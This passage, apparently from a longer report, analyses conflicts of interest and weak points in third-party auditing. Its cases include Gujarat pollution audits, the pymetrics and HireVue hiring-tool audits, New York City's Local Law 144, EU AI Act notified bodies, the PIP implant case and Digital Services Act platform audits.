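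The common pool has the best evidence behind it, though it was tested as part of Gujarat's package of reforms. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends a version for AI, in which a regulator or accreditation body chooses the auditor or a central fund pays. The money can still come from the companies. Gujarat made its reform permanent in 2015, and J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors to plants at random and that plants pay a fixed price, whatever the auditor finds. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the reform also includes re-checks by academic auditors.

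India's national government has not fully copied this model. It issued nationwide rules for environmental auditors on 29 August 2025 (Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*). The rules provide for random assignment and bar auditors with ties to a project (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But companies can also hire auditors themselves, and the rules do not address the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor (Mongabay-India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). Random assignment probably applies only when the government commissions the audit.

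A regulator can also pay an assurer from its own budget, as the FCA pays Advai. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) considers having a public body appoint private auditors. This reduces conflicts of interest, but the auditor may still sell the company other services, and the extra bureaucracy may cause delays. Private auditors may get less access to evidence than the public body would. They also have a reason to please the regulator, as Advai does.

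Insurers have a direct interest in accurate assurance, but only about harm their policies cover. If an insurer covers a bank's losses from a faulty loan model, it loses money when the assurer overlooks the fault. But a model that wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants may never lead to a claim, because those applicants rarely learn why the bank refused them. An insurer competing for customers may also accept a cheap examination and raise its premiums to cover the extra risk.

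Donations can free an assurer from depending on its clients' fees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, relies largely on donations. But donors may have strong views about which risks matter, and an evaluator that hopes for another grant has reason to study those risks first. Donations are also unlikely to pay for thousands of routine reviews of loan models.

### What is harder to re-check in AI

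The Gujarat re-checks worked because two competent people who measure the same smoke with the same equipment should get similar results. If one reports 140 milligrams and the other regularly finds 300, the first should have to explain the difference. Some AI findings are nearly as easy to re-check. A second assurer can run a loan model on the same old applications and count the defaults again, if the bank has kept the same version of the model.

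Re-checks of a chatbot are less conclusive. Suppose an assurer asks 300 randomly chosen questions and reports six wrong answers (2%), and a re-checker asks another 300 and finds twelve (4%). A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if both did identical, honest work. With 3,000 questions each, the same gap of two percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A scheme that punished assurers based on small samples would punish some honest ones.

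Other conclusions depend on judgment, and two honest assurers can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate or whether a test resembles real use. This weakens the deterrent because softening is harder to prove. If someone re-checks a quarter of all reports but can prove softening in only half of those cases, the chance of detection falls from 25% to 12.5%. The expected penalty in the earlier example falls to £250,000, less than the £400,000 that an assurer chosen by the client can gain by softening. Pay for accuracy could even do harm here, because an assurer whose bonus depends on agreeing with the re-checker may leave out an unusual danger that the re-checker will probably miss.

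Gujarat's plants also could not legally refuse an audit. The regulator could close a plant that failed to submit one, although about 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. A company that buys AI assurance voluntarily can withdraw if it dislikes the assurer it is assigned. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving auditors whom the developer did not select early access to general-purpose models, but someone would need the power to make developers accept them.

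Random assignment also costs more when an assurer needs months to understand a system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. New assurers then have to learn the system less often, but each assurer and client have more time to become friendly.

Planted faults could substitute for an agreed reading. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An organiser of AI assurance could similarly build a loan model that it knows underestimates defaults among self-employed borrowers, and send it to assurers as if it were a normal job. If an assurer reported no problem, the organiser would know without a second opinion that the assurer had been careless or lenient. But assurers may recognise the test and work harder on it than usual, and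 planted faults may be easier to find than those developers create by accident.

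## Audits of hiring algorithms and New York City's bias audit law

An honest and careful assurer can still mislead people if it answers a narrow question and the client presents the answer as broader than it is. Audits of hiring software show how this happens, because several of the reports and one of the contracts are public. Two suppliers, pymetrics and HireVue, volunteered for outside audits in 2020. New York City has required audits by law since July 2023.

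Many of these audits rely on the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US guidelines. It divides the share of each group that an employer selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If an employer selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral process puts one group at a substantial disadvantage.

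### Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics

pymetrics asked job applicants to play twelve online games. Some of the employer's best staff, usually 50 to 100 people, had already played them, and a model picked out applicants who played in similar ways. Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on thousands of past players who had disclosed their sex and race, and checked the results against the four-fifths rule.

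*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) describes how researchers at Northeastern University examined that check in summer 2020. They asked whether the code applied the rule correctly and whether any model used race or sex as an input. They also asked whether corrupted data or a careless employee could get a biased model past the check, and whether the way pymetrics prepared its data distorted the result.

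pymetrics gave the researchers its source code and the working files for seven models, one of them with its full data. The researchers kept their planned tests secret from the company. They had to trust that the code was what pymetrics really used, although they did watch an employee build and release a model.

Northeastern University published its contract with pymetrics, which paid the university $104,465 in three instalments. The researchers say all of it arrived before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold the fee over a bad result. The university had the final say over the text. pymetrics could read a draft 30 days before publication, have its trade secrets removed, start fixing any faults and have the fixes mentioned. It could also use the university's name in a press release about the project, whatever the result. The lead researcher, Christo Wilson, promised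 not to work for pymetrics' competitors (Northeastern University, *Algorithm Audits*), which protected the company's secrets but not his impartiality.

pymetrics passed. The researchers could not get a biased model past the check by corrupting the data. They did find that nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the check and releasing a model anyway. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the researchers considered reasonable.

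The researchers had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They did not audit pymetrics' checks on models already in use, or investigate whether the games identified people who would be good at the job. In HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), Wilson said he was not a cognitive scientist and did not feel qualified to judge the games. In the same article, Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI audit organisation ForHumanity, dismissed both the pymetrics and HireVue reports as "a consulting gig" because the field had no independent standards. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) proposes a method of auditing hiring tools that identifies the assumptions used to justify them. Wilson's team did not examine those assumptions.

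Wilson and colleagues defend the audit's narrow scope, arguing that auditors have nothing to audit against unless a company commits to clear criteria beforehand. The company, pymetrics, had been interested in testing combined demographic groups, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise could have exposed it to legal challenge. Wilson and colleagues also defend accepting payment for the audit, arguing that a custom of unpaid audits would shut out auditors without other income and exploit graduate students.

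The researchers listed everything their audit excluded, but the company described the audit less precisely in its publicity. Pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, said the company had hired the team to make sure its tests did not have a disparate impact on race or gender, according to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*. But the team had audited a check that pymetrics ran on past players before launch, which is weaker evidence about the people who later applied for each job.

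### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. According to its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), ORCAA looked for fairness problems in one use of HireVue's software, the hiring of students and others early in their careers. The software scored recorded video interviews and games in eight areas, such as adaptability. The employer then interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

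ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It did not examine the code or the training data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affected people.

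HireVue paid for the audit, but the report does not give the fee. HireVue posted the report on its website, where readers had to accept a legal agreement before seeing it, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

ORCAA concluded that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit also led HireVue to start scoring very short answers by algorithm. Its software had been sending these answers to human reviewers, and minority candidates gave them more often. The change removed the difference in how often each group went to a reviewer, but the report does not mention whether candidates who gave short answers then did better or worse.

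ORCAA wrote that its work was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the use it had examined was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. It also relied on HireVue to say whether the promised fixes were in place.

HireVue (2021) announced the audit in a press release with a headline about leading the industry. The release quoted ORCAA's conclusion but changed "The assessments" to "[HireVue] assessments". A reader could take the new wording to mean all of HireVue's assessments, although in the report the original phrase meant the ones ORCAA had examined.

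Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. HireVue's chief executive disputed this, and the company pointed out that it had made the report available and that the release specified which use ORCAA had examined. Zuloaga added that ORCAA had asked for a single use case and that the two had chosen a "representative" one. That account seems inconsistent with ORCAA's own description.

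O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. Her colleague Jacob Appel replied to the critics in VentureBeat, linking complaints about how HireVue released the results to the lack of legal standards for audits. Engler wrote in the original article, which Low (2021) reposted, that ORCAA had proposed wider examinations but had very little leverage over its client.

In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler notes that the more thorough audit came from academics with other sources of income, and the less thorough one from a firm that depended on audit fees. Two cases cannot establish that the fees explain the difference, especially since the teams also had different skills and methods. But clients do have a reason to prefer a narrow scope. O'Neil said that potential clients most often turned her down because their lawyers feared she would find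 a problem they could not fix, and they could then no longer claim ignorance.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City decided in November 2021 to make audits compulsory. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results before using the tool and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation.

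The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool scores candidates, the ratio is the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants, divided by the highest such share of any group.

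Local Law 144 does not set a pass mark. In one of the city's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the figure as evidence in a lawsuit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave it to the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

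### Who counts as an independent auditor

The city defines an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. It then rules out three kinds of tie:

- The auditor must never have taken part in using, developing or distributing the tool.
- During the audit, the auditor must not have an employment relationship with the tool's supplier or with an employer that uses it or wants to.
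- During the audit, the auditor must not have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies.

These rules deal mainly with two of the five threats to an assurer's judgment, self-review and, in part, self-interest. The ban on past involvement is strict because it has no time limit, but it is unclear whether a consultant who advised a supplier on reducing bias has taken part in "developing" the tool. The other two bans apply only while the audit lasts. A supplier's sales manager could resign and start auditing its product days later, as long as selling the product did not count as distributing it. An auditor could also negotiate during the audit for a job with the supplier that starts when the audit ends.

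The rules do not address whether the audit fee is itself a financial interest, but it probably does not count as one. In ordinary speech it would, since an auditor who expects £50,000 from a supplier has money at stake. But the city refers to a financial interest "in" a company, and accountants use that phrase for shares, loans and similar holdings, and deal with fees separately. In the city's examples, suppliers and employers also arrange audits. If the fee counted, an auditor could work only for free or for a payer with no connection to the tool, and the city would surely have mentioned so drastic a rule.

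The fee therefore almost certainly does not disqualify an auditor. An auditor that earns 90% of its income from one supplier, or hopes to sell that supplier software for correcting bias, probably qualifies too. The city does not limit either kind of dependence or require the auditor to disclose it. Northeastern's researchers went further than the law would have required by making sure they were paid before they delivered their findings.

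### What an honest impact ratio can hide

An auditor can calculate every ratio correctly and still give a false impression. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and the auditor combines their records:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
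| Both employers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.96 |

At Employer A, women do much worse than men. If the tool treated the sexes equally, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Employer B has equal rates and nine times as many applicants, so combining the two employers' data hides the gap at Employer A.

The city allows Employer A to publish the 0.96. An employer may rely on an audit of several employers' combined data if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. In one example in the rules, an employer with three years of data, enough for a statistically sound audit of its own, may use either kind of audit, so it can choose the one with the more favorable result.

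Pooling data from several employers can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose one employer selects 10% of all applicants and another selects 50%, with no difference between the sexes at either. If 900 women and 100 men apply to the first, and 100 women and 900 men apply to the second, the pooled selection rate is 14% for women and 46% for men, a ratio of 0.30.

Pooling data is sensible when an employer has never used a tool and so has no records of its own, or when a small employer may have too few applicants in some groups for a meaningful ratio. Pooling can hide differences between employers, and the simplest remedy is for the auditor to publish each employer's ratio next to the pooled one, with names removed if necessary.

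Ratios based on the median score can also hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But the employer can interview only the 20 highest scorers, of whom 18 are men and two are women. The impact ratio for getting an interview is 0.11. The rules require an auditor of a scoring tool to calculate only the ratio based on the median.

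The ratios exclude applicants who do not disclose their sex or race, although the summary must give their number. In one of the city's examples, this excludes 250 applicants, nearly 9% of everyone the tool assessed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas, which developed software for these audits.

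The ratio also does not measure whether a tool chooses good employees. A tool that picked names at random would score close to 1.00 with enough applicants. Even so, the policy scholar Mark MacCarthy told HR Brew that the four-fifths test was good enough to start with, and that it would be a mistake to wait a decade or two for a better audit. He has a point, as long as nobody treats a good ratio as proof of a tool's overall quality.

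### pymetrics again, one position at a time

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, showed that pooling hid disparities in practice. The researchers analysed pymetrics' recommendations at 156 employers. The data covered more than 4 million applications for 1,746 positions, according to Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

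pymetrics had earlier combined all its employers and positions and found no disparity large enough to attract legal scrutiny. When the researchers took each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of them. Those positions received 25.87% of all the applications that Black applicants made. Even grouping positions by occupation was enough to hide the disparities. The researchers also found that New York's guidance appears to tell auditors to pool data in this way.

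These results are consistent with the 2020 audit, in which Wilson's team confirmed that pymetrics properly tested its models on a reference group of past players. Applicants for a particular job may differ from that group, so a model that passes on the reference group can fail on the applicants. Wilson and colleagues had warned of this and regarded pymetrics' later checks on real applicants as a reasonable safeguard, but their audit did not cover those checks.

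Under New York City's Local Law 144, BABL AI (2023) audited pymetrics' statements about its testing, aiming for reasonable assurance that they contained no material misstatement. It expressly did not decide whether the law covered the tool. An employer that read only "passed an independent audit" would not know these limits. Standard Chartered, which uses pymetrics' games, has a public summary on its website in which Harver, the owner of pymetrics, tells applicants that BABL AI's results indicate "our assessments are fair". Harver adds that the assessments meet "the required standards for fairness", although Local Law 144 contains no such standards.

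The 2026 study was possible only because pymetrics volunteered its data under an agreement that protected the researchers' independence. In *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues call the need for independent research the key lesson of their work. But they worry that their findings may discourage other suppliers from sharing data.

### Few published audits and weak enforcement

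Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interviewer's mark equal weight is therefore exempt, and outsiders cannot see the weights. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for situations like this, where a missing audit is not evidence of a violation.

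Employers' discretion also skews which audits get published. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose 20 employers commission audits and five get ratios below 0.8. If those five then decide that the law does not cover them and publish nothing, every published audit will report ratios of at least 0.8, even if all 20 auditors did honest work.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that New York City's bias audit law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people in the field disagreed about who was a legitimate auditor. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Groves and colleagues counted only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

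The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

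The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt). Stricter enforcement would raise the cost of ignoring the law. In theory, an employer that uses an unaudited tool every day for a year already risks more than $500,000 in penalties. As of June 2026, the law still required an annual audit, a published summary and ten-day notice, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026).

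Better enforcement against employers would still do little about lenient auditors, because Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies. These either choose an auditor themselves or rely on one their supplier chose. The city does not license auditors, and it has nothing like Gujarat's random assignment or unannounced re-checks. It may therefore take no action against an auditor who leaves out a group of applicants whose inclusion would make the results look worse.

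## European law: when an outside assessor is required and what ties are forbidden

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed rules for outside assessors but lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own work. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to get an outside audit of every hiring tool its law covers but regulates the auditors lightly.

"High-risk" is a legal category for AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Before launch, the provider (the company that develops the system and sells or uses it under its own name) must show that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. EU law calls this conformity assessment. For some systems, it must involve a notified body, which is an assessor that a member state has vetted and designated. Notified bodies are mostly private companies.

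### Which systems need a notified body

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one.

Of the eight areas in Annex III, only biometrics can require a notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of that part of the Act. This area covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. The provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied either harmonised standards, which are technical standards that EU law accepts as evidence of compliance, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If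 neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. The standards are late, and if there are still no standards or specifications when the high-risk requirements take effect for biometrics in December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

In the other seven areas, the provider assesses its own system. The Commission can extend the notified-body requirement to them, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

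For regulated products, the AI Act uses the assessment procedure in each product's own law. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four staff members of Germany's national accreditation body, maps these procedures and identifies a gap. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product already needs third-party assessment. Under most of the product laws, whether a product needs that assessment doesn't depend on whether it contains AI, so a manufacturer can add a risky AI component to a lightly regulated product without triggering the AI Act's requirements.

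Their most worrying example is custom-made software that guides a diagnosis where a wrong decision could kill the patient. Medical device law puts such software in its highest risk class, but it exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment unless they are implants in that class. The software is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act's rule for products that need such assessment.

Jacobs and colleagues also criticised some of the borrowed procedures for leaving out the manufacturer's quality management system, which is how a company controls its own work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, appears to fix this by adding a check of that system to every such assessment. But the amendment confirms that a manufacturer need not hire a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law covering the product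 allows self-assessment under harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still choose self-assessment, as long as it also applies standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements.

### A credit-scoring system from supplier to bank

Suppose the supplier in the earlier examples sells its loan model to a bank in the EU after the requirements take effect. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies. These are the steps before the bank can use the model:

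1. The supplier works out whether the model is high-risk. Annex III has an exemption for systems that perform only a minor task, but a provider cannot use it for a system that profiles people, as a credit score does.

2. The supplier follows the self-assessment procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the model, and plans to monitor it, as the documentation describes.

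3. The supplier signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product or its documents, and registers the model in an EU database.

4. The bank assesses how its use of the model could affect people's fundamental rights and sends the results to the authority that supervises it. Under the 2026 amendments it can reuse parts of its data protection assessment.

No step requires an outside assessor. A bank that sees the CE mark may think a laboratory has tested the model, when only the supplier has. The bank can check for an identification number, which follows the mark if a notified body took part in the assessment.

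The bank may still hire a reviewer, and the Act makes that reviewer's job easier if the bank builds the supplier's model into its own scoring system. The bank then becomes the provider of that system, and the supplier must agree in writing to give the bank the information and technical access it needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendments, a supplier that fails to do so risks a fine. SR 26-2 gives American banks no similar way to compel disclosure, and acknowledges that a supplier may withhold its code and data.

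### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The scheme no longer covers machinery, so the Commission must write AI requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

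Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so selling one copy in time also exempts later copies. A supplier that sells its loan model to a single bank in November 2027 could sell the same version to a hundred others in 2028 without ever assessing its conformity. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

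This gives suppliers a reason to leave an old model alone, which is bad in lending because credit models usually need correction as borrowers and the economy change. A supplier may put off a redesign that would improve the model's predictions because the redesign would bring the model under the Act.

Once a provider has assessed a system, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Systems that keep learning after launch are exempt for changes the provider planned in advance and described in its documentation. The quality of their first assessment therefore matters for longer than it would for a fixed product.

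### What ties a notified body may not have

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and any other company with an economic interest in the system. Independence from competitors is useful because an assessor that works for a rival may have a reason to be harsh.

A notified body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using any high-risk AI system, including those they do not assess. Credit-scoring models are high-risk, so a consultancy that builds them for banks could not become a notified body for biometric systems. A bank could still hire the consultancy to validate another firm's credit model.

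The Act bars a notified body from any activity, consulting in particular, that might conflict with its independence of judgment in the assessments it is designated for. A body that told a provider how to pass an assessment and then carried it out would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether another company in the same corporate group could sell the advice, because the ban names only the body, its top managers and its assessors. If that company made most of its money from the provider, it would create much the same self-interest threat.

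Article 31 does not list forbidden shareholdings, but an assessor that owned shares in a provider could hardly claim to be independent of it. The article also sets no cooling-off period, so someone who leaves a provider's engineering team could assess its next product soon afterwards, unless the notified body's own procedures prevent it.

Article 31 also lacks an explicit ban on tying assessors' pay to results. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template for EU product laws, forbids basing the pay of a body's managers and assessors on the number of assessments they carry out or on the outcomes. The legislators drew on this template for the AI Act but left out that ban. The Act does require notified bodies to have procedures that protect impartiality, and a bonus for every pass would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. A bonus for completing more assessments would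 be easier to defend, even though it rewards haste.

Under these rules, the provider still hires and pays the assessor, and it may choose any notified body in the EU that is designated for its type of system. A body known for strictness could lose business to a more lenient one in another country. The main exception in the original Act is for systems meant for police, immigration and asylum authorities, where a public authority acts as the notified body.

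The European Union added another exception in 2026 for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The provider still pays the body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly.

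The new procedure resembles the section 166 reviews in which a British regulator appoints the reviewer and the bank pays. A notified body that reports a fault no longer has to fear that the provider will choose someone else for the next assessment. But the procedure will probably cover few systems, mostly biometric ones, because the other uses in Annex III don't require a notified body.

### Who supervises the assessors

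Each member state has a notifying authority that vets, designates and monitors notified bodies. The text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the authority to be free of conflicts of interest with these bodies, and allows the state to assign the vetting and monitoring to its national accreditation body. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*, the Commission must investigate when there is reason to doubt that a notified body is competent or still meets the rules. If a member state does not correct a failure, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the body's designation.

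Under the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission must keep an up-to-date public list of designated bodies. Providers can check that list rather than rely on an assessor's publicity. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a testing company, announced that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch accreditation council had recognised its competence to assess all three kinds of biometric system. But accreditation only supports a body's application for designation, and DEKRA's announcement does not mention designation by a member state.

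Bodies that already assess other products may carry out many of the first assessments. Under the 2026 amendments, a body designated under, say, medical device law can assess AI in those devices before it is designated under the AI Act, though it must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. This is supposed to depend on an earlier check of the body's independence and competence. While the amendments were under discussion, BSI (2026), a certification company with an interest in the rules, pointed out that the authorities had checked whether these bodies had staff who could assess medical devices, and could not have checked for skills that the AI Act introduced later. Such an assessor could have none of the forbidden ties and still accept a developer's explanations because nobody on its staff knows enough to question them.

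### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The EU has relied on notified bodies for decades, and their best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP's design file specified medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world. A court later sent the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

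PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Its job was to approve PIP's quality management system, examine the design file for the implants, and visit periodically to check whether PIP followed its procedures. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants themselves tested. TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it too.

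Checking the records might have been enough. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel a year. If its invoices show that it bought only ten tonnes of the approved gel that year, an inspector can tell that something is wrong without opening an implant.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 and made a similar argument about invoices and delivery notes. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court said the assessments exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from a notified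 body.

National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 but ruled in another PIP case in 2020 that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's ruling in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal held the company liable in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

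PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, but the case is poor evidence that the fee corrupted the inspectors. They could meet their legal duties without ever looking where PIP was cheating, so they could have missed the fraud even if they had no wish to please PIP. They might also have missed it if a regulator had appointed them and given them the same task.

The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. *Annex VII* of the AI Act provides for continued surveillance of the provider's quality management system by notified bodies, but it does not require unannounced visits.

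A dishonest AI provider could copy PIP by submitting one version of a model for assessment and selling another. The researchers who audited pymetrics worried about this because they had to trust that the code they received was the code in use. If the model runs on the buyer's own computers, the buyer can easily check that it has the assessed version. The assessor computes a hash of the model file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and the buyer checks that its copy produces the same one. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the buyer has no file to check, so someone would have to inspect the servers or compare the model's answers with those the assessor recorded.

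### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, which include assessing and reducing the risks that its recommendation algorithms create. These audits happen while the service is in use, so they cannot stop a harmful launch. But the auditor can examine how the system has affected users, which an assessor before deployment has to predict.

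The limits on auditors are more specific than those on notified bodies:

| Tie | Notified body under the AI Act | Auditor under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Other services | No consulting that might conflict with independent judgment | No non-audit services on the audited matters for 12 months before and 12 months after |
| Length of the relationship | No limit in Article 31 | No more than ten consecutive years of these audits |
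| Pay linked to the result | No explicit ban in Article 31 | Ban on fees that depend on the result |
| Work for competitors | Must be independent of them | No explicit ban |

The ban's 12 months after the audit matter most for limiting the influence of a possible next contract, because an auditor cannot find fault with a platform's risk controls and immediately sell it a repair. But the ban covers only services related to the audited matters. A firm might earn €2 million from auditing a platform and €30 million from advising it on tax, and a harsh report could put the tax work at risk.

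Ten years is also long compared with Gujarat's limit of three consecutive years for an auditor at the same plant, and even with that limit Gujarat's audits were unreliable. A ban on fees that depend on the result stops a platform from paying extra for a favourable opinion, but the platform can still hire a different auditor the next year.

The companies published the first round of reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist in assessing AI systems. The platforms chose these firms themselves, as clients do in financial auditing.

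For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a fairly careful platform has a 95% chance of passing each of 50 duties, independently of the others, its chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. A careless platform would also get a negative opinion, so readers have to compare the separate conclusions to tell the two apart.

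Those conclusions also depend on what the auditor counts as compliance. The law requires platforms to reduce their risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. Brown noted that the first auditors had to fill such gaps with their own criteria. A platform therefore has a reason to choose an auditor whose criteria are easy to meet.

The Digital Services Act makes it harder for a platform to hide an audit's result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, and it must justify any it rejects. It must later publish both the audit report and its own response. It can remove confidential passages from the public versions, but the Commission gets the full text. New York's banking regulator wanted a similar record of consultants' advice that was rejected, but only the regulator would see it.

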